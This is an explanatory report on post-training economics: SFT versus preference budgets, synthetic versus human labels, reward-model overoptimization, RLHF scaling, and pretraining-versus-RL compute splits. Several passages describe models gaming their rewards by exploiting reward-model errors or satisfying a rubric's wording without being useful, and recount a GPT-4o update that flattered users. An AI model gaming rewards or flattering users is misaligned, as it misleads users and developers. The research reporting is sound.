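Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their results for mathematics and precise instructions at several price ratios, with demonstrations costing from a fifth to ten times as much as preference labels. In most cases it was still best to buy some demonstrations first and then put more of the budget into preferences. A large SFT share was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than labels.

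A split by number of examples can look very different in dollars. If s is the share of examples that are demonstrations and ρ is the price of a demonstration divided by the price of a label, then

share of money spent on demonstrations = ρs ÷ (ρs + 1 − s)

| Price of a demonstration, relative to a label | Money on demonstrations when they are 10% of examples | When they are 25% |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2% | 6% |
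| The same | 10% | 25% |
| Twice | 18% | 40% |
| Five times | 36% | 63% |
| Ten times | 53% | 77% |

When a demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference label, a developer who follows the advice to buy three labels for every demonstration spends more than three quarters of the money on SFT. If the first thousand demonstrations produce most of the improvement, buying fewer makes more sense as their price rises.

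Many developers now face the opposite ratio. Lambert writes that synthetic data has largely replaced human data for SFT, because strong models write better answers than most people can provide at scale, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems. The evidence for synthetic preferences is mixed, and leading laboratories still treat human preference labels as a competitive advantage. At GPT-4o's early-2025 price, 10,000 short mathematics demonstrations cost $23, about as much as 23 human labels at a dollar each. A developer who buys synthetic demonstrations and human preferences can therefore get as many demonstrations as are useful and still spend nearly all the money on preferences, whatever the best split by number of examples.

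### Are human preference labels worth the price?

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Balancing the Budget*, compared human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. It priced human data at $1.30 per example, based on what an earlier project had paid crowd workers. Synthetic examples cost about 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization. For helpfulness, $1,000 therefore bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

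The researchers trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first with SFT on the preferred responses and then with DPO on the pairs. Most of the improvement from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which it levelled off. HelpSteer3, the best human data for helpfulness, had barely improved the models at $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. In summarization, human data never caught up with synthetic data. A $13,000 mixture of the two didn't beat the better source alone, but the researchers tried only mixtures with at least 95% of the money spent on human data.

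The source of the human labels mattered too. Labels inferred from Reddit scores eventually left all three models worse than before training. The researchers think this is partly because Reddit scores also reflect humor and visibility, and partly because training on forum comments moved the models away from the style the judge rewarded.

These results depend on a language model as the judge. It agreed with two human annotators, both members of the team, in 66% to 78% of comparisons, while the annotators agreed with each other in 60% to 80%. It is therefore usable for judging large differences. But an 8-billion-parameter model generated the synthetic responses, and the trained models were about the same size, so the study doesn't show how much human preferences add to a frontier model.

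The experiment also shows that a developer doesn't always have to choose between demonstrations and preferences, because the preferred response in each pair can also serve as a demonstration. Raghavendra and colleagues used different prompts in the two stages because reusing prompts had hurt performance. Banerjee and colleagues reused whole examples and still got large gains, but they didn't test whether separate prompts would have worked better. When new demonstrations are expensive, reusing preferred responses is worth trying first.

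### How much does the exact split matter?

Wang and colleagues looked for a range of good splits instead of a single best one. If r is the share of the budget spent on SFT and P(r) is the resulting score, the near-optimal region is

{ r : P(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × the highest score at any split }

where ε is the loss that the developer will tolerate. If the best split scores 80 and ε is 10%, every split that scores at least 72 belongs to the region.

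They used the same four kinds of task and the same five SFT shares, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They tested Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, though they tested the largest only on mathematics and precise instructions. Scores were noisy below 5,000 examples, so the main results cover larger budgets. With a 10% tolerance, the region covered 55% to 75% of the possible range for most tasks. GRPO results were similar to DPO results but noisier, especially on helpfulness.

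The region generally widened as models grew, but Wang and colleagues caution that part of this comes from how the tolerance is defined. A 10% tolerance allows a loss of 2 points when the best score is 20 and 7 points when it is 70, so a better model is allowed a larger loss even if the split matters just as much. When they allowed every model in a family the same loss in points, the widening mostly remained for Qwen but weakened for Llama. In mathematics it reversed, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama had only one acceptable split.

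A percentage tolerance can also hide most of the benefit of training. On helpfulness, Qwen2.5-7B scored about 2.0 before finetuning and about 2.3 after. Ten percent of 2.3 is 0.23, so a split could lose about three quarters of that 0.3-point gain and still count as near-optimal. The helpfulness score also comes from a reward model, so its zero is arbitrary. Adding 10 to every score would put every split within 10% of the best without changing which responses are better. The results for mathematics and precise instructions are more meaningful because those scores are percentages of correct answers or instructions followed.

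### Do the two studies disagree?

One study found that a good split can save three quarters of the data, while the other found that most splits give nearly the same score. Both can be true because scores rise slowly with more data, so even a small difference in score can take much more data to make up. On the power-law curves that *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* fitted to SFT, raising a score that falls short by a fraction ε to the target takes (1 − ε)^(−b) times as much data, where a larger b means slower improvement.

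| Task (Llama-3-8B) | Data needed to make up a 5% shortfall | A 10% shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Precise instructions, closely matched training data | 1.8 times | 3.5 times |
| Precise instructions, general training data | 3.0 times | 9.3 times |

A split can therefore fall within the 10% tolerance and still waste more than half the annotation money. Losing a few percent may not matter to a developer with a fixed dataset, but the split should matter much more to one who is buying data to reach a target score.

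This explanation works less well for mathematics, where a fourfold difference in data on the same curve corresponds to a shortfall of about 17%, outside the 10% tolerance. However, the curves describe SFT alone, and scores may rise more slowly in a pipeline that also uses preferences.

The studies also differ in ways that could make the second set of curves flatter. Wang and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with a reference summary, whereas Raghavendra and colleagues asked GPT-4o which summary was better. Summaries can improve noticeably without sharing more words with the reference. Wang and colleagues also used learning rates one fifth as high and mostly made one pass over the data instead of two, so finetuning probably changed their models less.

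Both studies used LoRA. Zhang and colleagues found that extra finetuning data helped less with LoRA than with full finetuning, so the split might matter more when a developer updates all the weights. Each run also covered only one task, with training data that closely matched the test, so neither study shows how to divide a budget for an assistant that has to do all four tasks and many others.

The five-point grid is also coarse in the most important range, jumping from 0% to 25% SFT when the cold-start problem appears between 0% and 10%. Wang and colleagues found similar overall trends with nine points, but their lowest point above zero was 12.5%.

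The shift towards preferences as budgets grow may not apply to compute. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that, for a given level of pretraining, the share of finetuning compute spent on SFT should rise as the finetuning budget grows. It also finds that reinforcement learning should get a larger share when pretraining is better or when SFT labels contain more errors. A developer with flawed demonstrations therefore has another reason to limit the SFT share.

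### Finding the split with a small model

Splits that work for a small model usually work for a larger one in the same family. Wang and colleagues recommend trying the five SFT shares on the smallest model, keeping those that score within 5% to 10% of the best, and using the midpoint of the remaining shares for the large model. In their runs on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, this method gave an acceptable split 94.3% of the time at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at 10%.

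They also compared splits found on a small model with dividing the budget in half. The table shows how often each approach gave an acceptable split for the larger models.

| Task | Small model, 5% tolerance | Half and half, 5% | Small model, 10% tolerance | Half and half, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 95% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| Llama, precise instructions | 95% | 40% | 95% | 70% |
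| Qwen 2.5, precise instructions | 90% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing the budget in half is therefore a reasonable guess only for a developer who can accept a 10% loss. A developer can search for a better split with five runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, which cost about $2 in total, the same as one run of the 8-billion-parameter model.

However, the search needs much more annotation than the final run. To try everything from pure SFT to pure preferences with a budget of 10,000 examples, a developer needs 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 preference labels, which is twice the budget. Even without the two extremes, the search needs 7,500 of each. At a dollar per annotation, that would add at least $5,000 to a $10,000 budget. The search makes sense when the data already exists, or when cheap synthetic data can replace the human data.

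Searching with a smaller budget can also give the wrong split, because the best split changes with the budget. Scores after SFT can't replace the full comparison either. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that repeating the same SFT examples for more passes often raised these scores steadily, but that high scores didn't reliably predict how much the model would gain from reinforcement learning.

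Buying in stages avoids most of this expense. The first thousand or so examples can all be demonstrations, since SFT alone works best at that size and preference training needs a finetuned model to start from. The developer can then buy a small batch of each kind of data, train a small model through both SFT and preference training with each batch, and spend the next part of the budget on whichever kind improves the final model more per dollar.

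## When does spending more on RLHF stop paying?

A developer can spend more on RLHF by buying more preference labels, training a larger reward model, or running more reinforcement learning against its existing reward model. More reinforcement learning is the easiest to try and the first to make the answers worse. A language model that trains for long enough starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is called overoptimization, and its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

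### How true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human raters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses with the gold model and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

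They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence:

KL = average of ln [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

The average is over prompts x and the model's own responses y, where p is the model in training and p₀ is the SFT model. The usual RLHF objective penalizes this KL. The distance measure is d = √KL. If the model's responses are typically about 55 times as likely as under the SFT model, KL is about 4 and d is about 2.

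With reinforcement learning, the gain in gold reward over the SFT model followed

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each reward model (this β is not the weight of the penalty). The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

d* = e^(α/β − 1)

where the gain is β × d*. Gao and colleagues plot α and β without listing their values, but the shape of the curve relative to its own peak is the same for any values:

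R(d) ÷ R(d*) = (d/d*) × (1 − ln(d/d*))

| Distance, relative to the peak | KL, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1/16 | 60% |
| One half | 1/4 | 85% |
| The same | 1 | 100% |
| Twice | 4 | 61% |
| 2.7 times | 7.4 | 0% |
| Three times | 9 | −30% |

Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Training for half as many steps as it takes to reach the peak therefore achieves about 85% of the possible gain, while training for twice as many achieves 61%. Nobody knows in advance where the peak is, so it's better to stop a little early.

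The researchers also tried best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The first response was a rambling answer about mussels. The best of 10 was "A sponge", and the best of 100 was a tornado full of sharp debris. The small reward model scored the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, whereas the gold model scored them 0.48 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge, so the gold model's scores are imperfect too.

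Random error in the reward model can explain why true reward grows more slowly than the score. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, true reward rises only half as much as the score. But these errors alone would never make true reward fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any the reward model was trained on. For instance, if the longer answer were better in every labeled pair, the reward model would keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps.

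In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early and did not raise the peak. Its weight still needs tuning. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues got the best human ratings with a weight of about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ones with 0 or 2. Methods that skip the reward model, such as DPO, also suffer from overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 follow-up, found that the same formula fits these methods well, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward.

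### What a bigger reward model or more labels adds

In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. A lower β moves the peak further out and makes it higher. For example, if α is three times β, cutting β by 10% moves the peak 40% further from the start and raises the peak gain by 26%.

More labels also helped, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than always guessing 50%, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the data barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686 and four passes to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

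Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the quality of possible responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

where K is the KL the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. That is why the number of labels enters through a logarithm. The formula also implies that a developer should allow more drift only as the label set grows.

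The test used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 labels. The peak gain rose almost linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of labels. On that trend, going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels adds 12% less gain than going from 1,000 to 10,000. At a dollar per label, the earlier step costs $9,000 and the later one $90,000, so a dollar spent on the later step buys about one eleventh as much gain.

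A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but under either curve each tenfold increase would add no more than the last. The experiment used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses instead of RLHF training. Extra labels always came with new prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so they may have helped more than extra labels on old prompts would.

### Does RLHF scale like pretraining?

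Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, varied most of the inputs a developer can spend money on. They trained more than 20 models from the Chinese GLM family, with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters. The table shows results for the 9-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. Its average column covers five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, depend heavily on pretraining.

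| Training | Responses per prompt | Average score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 50.7 | 71.4 |
| 9-billion-parameter reward model | 4 | 52.3 | 71.0 |
| 9-billion-parameter reward model | 16 | 53.0 | 71.1 |
| 32-billion-parameter reward model | 4 | 53.5 | 70.4 |
| 32-billion-parameter reward model | 16 | 53.6 | 69.4 |

Enlarging the reward model was a better use of resources than adding responses, but the smaller reward model did better on AlignBench, a test of general chat in Chinese. As more of the 200,000-plus available prompts were used, scores rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward kept climbing. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance, perhaps because good prompts are scarce.

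Larger language models also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the smallest language model to 1.9% for the largest. Gao and colleagues had seen the same pattern with models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A better model has less to gain from the same reward model, so the smaller gains don't necessarily mean RLHF works badly on large models.

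Hou and colleagues conclude that RLHF scales less efficiently than pretraining. In pretraining, each doubling of the data keeps removing a similar share of the reducible loss, more than a tenth in Zhang and colleagues' translation experiments. In Hou and colleagues' RLHF experiments, four times as many responses added 0.1 points on the benchmark with the larger reward model. The comparison is loose because a steady fall in loss can also produce small benchmark gains, and Hou and colleagues didn't pretrain models with matching compute. The results give little reason to skip a first round of RLHF, which uses very little compute compared with pretraining, but more reason not to run the same recipe for ten times as long.

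They trained their reward model on human preferences and on correct and incorrect answers in mathematics and code. Returns can be quite different when a program checks the answers during training.

Data for the reward model was the exception. On mathematics, the reward model's ability to pick good answers improved almost linearly with the number of different questions, and new questions helped more than extra solutions to old ones. Hou and colleagues therefore recommend training the reward model on as many varied prompts as possible, but using a moderate number of good prompts for reinforcement learning.

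### Fresh labels on the current model's answers

If the reward model fails because responses have moved away from its training data, the obvious remedy is to label the new responses. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this case. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one, the gain becomes

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d + β ln k)

At the old peak distance, two rounds would give 69% more than one. This optimistically assumes that the second round works as well as the first. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* that overoptimization tends to shrink over successive rounds. But the performance gains shrink too, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey.

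The largest measured saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026). They updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after every 64 labels. Gemma wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the system used the reward model's uncertainty to choose two of them for labeling. They also added a small positive constant to each reinforcement signal, which stopped the collapse that had ended earlier attempts at continuous training.

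With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels collected in advance. At a dollar per label, that would save more than $180,000. The researchers project that a million labels would match a billion, but that extrapolates far beyond their data.

The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The same simulator judged the final models, so the experiment doesn't show how large the saving would be with human labelers and judges. Labels would also have to arrive within minutes to keep the chips busy, but labeling companies typically deliver them in weekly batches. Retraining every few weeks is more practical and should provide some of the benefit.

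Other designs are meant to get more from each label. *AERO* (2026) uses several reward models and requests a label only when they disagree. When they agree, it uses their judgment to train the language model but not the reward models, which would otherwise reinforce their own mistakes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reuses existing labels and repeatedly corrects the reward model to suit the language model's current responses. It reached a higher final reward than standard PPO without new data.

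### AI labels, reasoning judges and rubrics

According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), the 2023 paper *RLAIF vs. RLHF* found that AI labels and human labels produced models of comparable quality. At GPT-4o's early-2025 price, $10,000 would buy about 9 million AI labels, or 10,000 human labels at a dollar each.

However, more labels only bring the reward model closer to the preferences of whoever wrote them. If an AI judge favours long answers, a reward model trained on 9 million of its labels will learn that preference very accurately. This may be why the gains from synthetic data levelled off so early in Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness experiment. It makes sense to buy AI labels first, then human labels for whatever the AI judge gets wrong.

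In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to compare short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. On a fixed test, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge at every size. But when the judges supplied fresh labels for DPO, the verdict-only judges produced the better story-writing model in seven of eight settings. The average difference at the peak was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two thirds of comparisons.

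One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and then fell to 501, so reasoning doesn't prevent overoptimization. Raychev and colleagues also found that an intermediate checkpoint of a reasoning judge trained a better policy than a later, more accurate checkpoint did. Developers should therefore choose a judge by training a small model with it, because accuracy on stored pairs can be misleading.

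The verdict-only advantage may be partly an artifact, because the gold judge was itself a verdict-only model and the two kinds of judge were trained differently. When a different, larger judge compared the best outputs in two settings, it preferred the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, about half. The benefit of judge size was clearer. With a 4-billion-parameter writer, replacing a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak by 231 points.

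Another approach is to score responses with a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A judge model checks the criteria one at a time, and a program adds up the points. For the cactus question, a rubric might add points for recommending fast drainage and subtract points for recommending manure. People write the criteria once, and the judge can then apply them to any number of responses. A reward built from separate criteria is easier to inspect than a single score, but the model can still exploit the rubric by satisfying its wording without being useful or by neglecting whatever the list leaves out.

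### What RLHF buys that demonstrations do not

The usual argument for RLHF is that judging is easier than writing. A labeler can recognize a better answer even if they would never have thought of it. The money saved by having people judge answers instead of writing them is clearest for expert work. Models show a similar gap between judging and writing. Hou and colleagues found that using the reward model to choose the best of several sampled answers improved scores much more than reinforcement learning did, so the model could already write better answers than it usually gave.

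RLHF also trains the model on its own mistakes. If an SFT model keeps recommending manure for cacti, a demonstration about roses won't correct it, but a labeler who sees two of its cactus answers can reject the one that recommends manure. The tenfold saving in the DeepMind experiment is the best evidence that labels on the model's current answers are more useful, though several other improvements contributed to it.

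SFT raises the probability of a demonstration even if the model would almost never have written it. The ideal result of RLHF only rescales the starting model's probabilities according to reward, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* points out, so a response with zero probability stays at zero. RLHF therefore favors good answers the model can already give, while answers it can't yet give require demonstrations or more pretraining.

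### Sameness, flattery and lost skills

The same rescaling explains why RLHF can make a model repetitive. With a low penalty weight, nearly all the probability goes to the few highest-scoring responses. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories the verdict-only model wrote at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge still rated them highly because it compared stories in pairs, so repetition across the whole set didn't affect its ratings. This is an extreme case from creative writing, but a developer who tracks only win rates would miss the repetition.

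A model learns to flatter when the reward itself favors flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that praised users excessively, and soon withdrew it. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had overpowered the main rewards. People often like flattery, so more of these ratings would only have reinforced it. Gao and colleagues' curve doesn't capture this problem, because it is measured against a gold model whose labels count as the truth.

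RLHF can also damage skills that the reward doesn't cover, as OpenAI saw in InstructGPT's benchmark scores. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, the PPO run with the larger reward model and 16 responses per prompt had the best PPO average but the worst MMLU score, two points below the SFT model's. Three of their four GRPO runs matched or beat the SFT model on MMLU, so the loss is avoidable.

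## How should compute be split between pretraining and reinforcement learning?

The experiments that measure this split use verifiable rewards, so their percentages don't apply directly to RLHF. A developer who put a quarter of a large compute budget into RLHF would probably overoptimize, training far past the point where output quality peaks. A better base model may also affect RLHF and RL with verifiable rewards differently. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, larger models gained less from RLHF, but in the chess experiments described below, models with more pretraining improved faster under RL.

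### How scores rise with RL compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours finding out how scores grow with RL compute. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tracked its pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

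R − R₀ = (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the pass rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the pass rate before RL.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the model would approach with unlimited RL.
- C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steep the curve is.

B was about 2 for the final recipe. At that value, a third of C_mid brings 10% of the total gain, C_mid brings 50%, three times C_mid brings 90%, and ten times brings 99%. Tripling compute from C_mid therefore adds 40% of the total gain, but roughly tripling it again adds only 9%.

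The curve is useful because it predicts long runs from shorter ones. The researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely matched the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. In an early version, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeat runs of the final recipe differed by only about 0.02. Larger batches and longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. Most other choices mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

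Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token, had a much higher performance ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. This suggests that a better base model can save a lot of RL, but Scout also needed more compute to pretrain. Khatri and colleagues took each base model as given and didn't count that compute, so their curve can show when further RL will bring little improvement, but not whether pretraining would have been a better use of the compute.

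### Chess as a test case

Finding the best split requires pretraining many models for different lengths of time and then running RL on each of them. This takes a lot of compute with ordinary language models, and it is hard to tell what a model learned from RL without knowing exactly what it had already learned from its web corpus. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, avoided both problems by training language models on chess. Small models can learn to play reasonably well, human games are plentiful, and a program can check every move.

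Their training had the usual three stages:

- Pretraining: the model learned to predict the next token in games from Lichess, a free chess site. Each move took four tokens, and the whole corpus held 54 billion.
- SFT: on 33,000 chess puzzles, the model learned to write out several possible continuations and then commit to one. This was its "reasoning", and it consisted entirely of chess moves. Another pretrained model had generated the continuations.
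- RL: the model attempted puzzles from a set of 62,300, eight times each. It received a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. For the main comparison, they ran RL on four of them (20, 50, 200 and 680 million), starting from checkpoints with different amounts of pretraining. That gave 36 combinations of model size and pretraining length, all of which had the same SFT.

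### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Most of the RL runs stopped well before their scores levelled off, so the researchers couldn't fit the whole S-curve. They replaced its middle part with a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, and then worked out how pretraining determines that line:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

- R is the share of medium-to-hard test puzzles that the model solves in a single attempt.
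- L is the pretraining loss, measured on human games the model hasn't seen. It depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of pretraining tokens, T.
- C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount, 10²⁰ FLOPs.
- f(L) is the score after exactly the reference amount of RL.
- g(N, T) is the slope, meaning the score gained from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

The fitted version of the first term was approximately

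f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × e^(−12.85 L)

On this curve, a model with a pretraining loss of 0.55 solves 14% of the puzzles after the reference amount of RL, and one with a loss of 0.50 solves 24%. Pretraining loss predicted the final score better as RL compute grew, with the rank correlation rising from 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. RL therefore did not let weakly pretrained models catch up.

The slope, which is the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, grew with the logarithms of pretraining tokens (T) and parameters (N). Across several refits of the law, each leaving out one model size, ten times as many pretraining tokens raised this gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters raised it by 0.4 to 1.4 points. More pretraining therefore gives a model a better start and also makes it learn somewhat faster from RL.

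The law is a straight line, which rises without limit, so it can't hold for very long RL runs. Only the 20-million-parameter runs were long enough to estimate performance ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% on a broader and easier set of puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss had higher ceilings.

The law predicted each run from the other 35 with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. When the researchers fitted the law without any runs of the largest model, its error on those runs was about 5 points. The law is therefore less reliable when extrapolating to larger models, which is what a developer would most want it for.

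### How the best split changes with the budget

For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share of compute in the best runs rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. With a small budget, the model was too weak for RL to help much, so more pretraining was the better use of compute. At larger budgets, pretraining on extra games lowered the loss less and less, and RL became the better use.

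But a developer with a larger budget can also train a larger model, which keeps pretraining worthwhile for longer. When Shen and colleagues used the law to choose model size, pretraining length and amount of RL together, the best RL share rose more slowly, from about 20% at the budget where a 50-million-parameter model was best to about 28% at the budget where a 680-million-parameter model was best. For a developer who hasn't fixed the model's size, these figures are more useful than the 5% to 32% range.

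Planning for RL barely changed the best number of pretraining tokens, which stayed close to the Chinchilla-style optimum for the compute spent on pretraining. For chess, this was more than 20 tokens per parameter at these scales, though it moved closer to 20 as compute grew.

The percentages imply something about the relative value of the two stages. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other makes no difference to the score, which means that

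RL compute ÷ pretraining compute = gain from 1% more RL ÷ gain from 1% more pretraining

A 1% increase in pretraining compute is worth four times as much as a 1% increase in RL compute when RL's share is 20%, and about 2.6 times as much when it is 28%. These figures ignore the small, fixed amount of compute used for SFT. A developer can estimate the two gains from a few small runs, and comparing them would be more informative than copying the chess percentages.

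The exact share also matters little, because a range of splits around the best one had predicted scores within half a percentage point of it. That whole range moved towards RL as the budget grew, so the trend towards RL is better supported than any particular percentage.

The percentages will probably differ for language. The chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens and need no knowledge of the world. Their loss also falls unusually fast with more data. Doubling the tokens removed about 38% of the data-dependent part of the loss, compared with about 18% in DeepMind's original Chinchilla fit for language. The researchers also report that an intended adjustment for longer contexts was missing during SFT, which lowered scores, particularly for the smaller models, and might have left more for RL to correct.

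### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues tested the law on text with a single 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% from mathematical web pages, and took 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then trained each checkpoint briefly while lowering the learning rate to zero, which avoids the learning-rate problem that affects many checkpoint studies. Finally, they gave all 14 the same SFT and the same kind of RL on mathematics problems.

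Lower pretraining loss again predicted higher scores after RL, and the slope again rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. This is evidence that the pattern holds outside chess. But the researchers used only one model size and didn't work out what share of compute RL should get, so nobody yet knows whether 20% to 28% is close to right for a language model.

### Does RL teach new abilities?

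How far the RL share should rise depends partly on what RL does to a model. If RL only makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, the gains end once the model solves them nearly every time, and further progress has to come from pretraining. If RL also teaches new abilities, it could stay worthwhile for much longer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case that it only improves reliability. They compared models before and after RL by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then for that problem

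pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An invented example with two problems shows why the choice of k matters:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A in one attempt | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of solving problem B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 40% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 50% |

RL makes this model much more likely to be right on a single attempt, but the model can no longer solve problem B at all. Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this tradeoff across several model families, in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The RL models scored higher at pass@1, but their base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a mathematics and science benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version at k = 128.

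Lucky guesses probably don't explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to grade-school problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and at least one of its correct answers had valid reasoning on 24 of them. The RL model had also solved 25, with valid reasoning at least once on 23. SFT on a stronger model's solutions let models solve problems that had been out of reach, so the limit seems to come from RL rather than from model size.

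However, most of the mathematics models in that study were trained with RL on standard school and competition problems, which pretraining already covers heavily. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) controlled what the model saw before RL. They pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic steps, then ran RL on problems of different lengths.

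On problems with 2 to 10 steps, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, RL also raised pass@128, by up to 42%, provided the training problems had 11 to 14 steps, which the base model could occasionally solve. Training on much easier or much harder problems worked less well. The researchers recommend choosing problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, which resembles what Barber and Denain heard from people in the industry.

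The same study found that RL's success depends on what the model saw in pretraining. In one test, the researchers changed the setting of the word problems, for example from a zoo to a school. If the new setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, RL couldn't teach the model to solve problems in it. With 1%, RL worked well even on the longest problems. Adding a small amount of the right text to pretraining may therefore help more than a great deal of extra RL. Using part of a fixed compute budget for mid-training on problems at the edge of the model's ability also beat using all of it for RL, by 10.8% on the hardest problems.

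Studies of how models combine skills support the same conclusion. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed when a problem required two of them together, and accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that RL could teach a model to solve chains of three to five parts, but only if the SFT data included some two-part examples. Without them, RL didn't help, even though the model had each separate skill.

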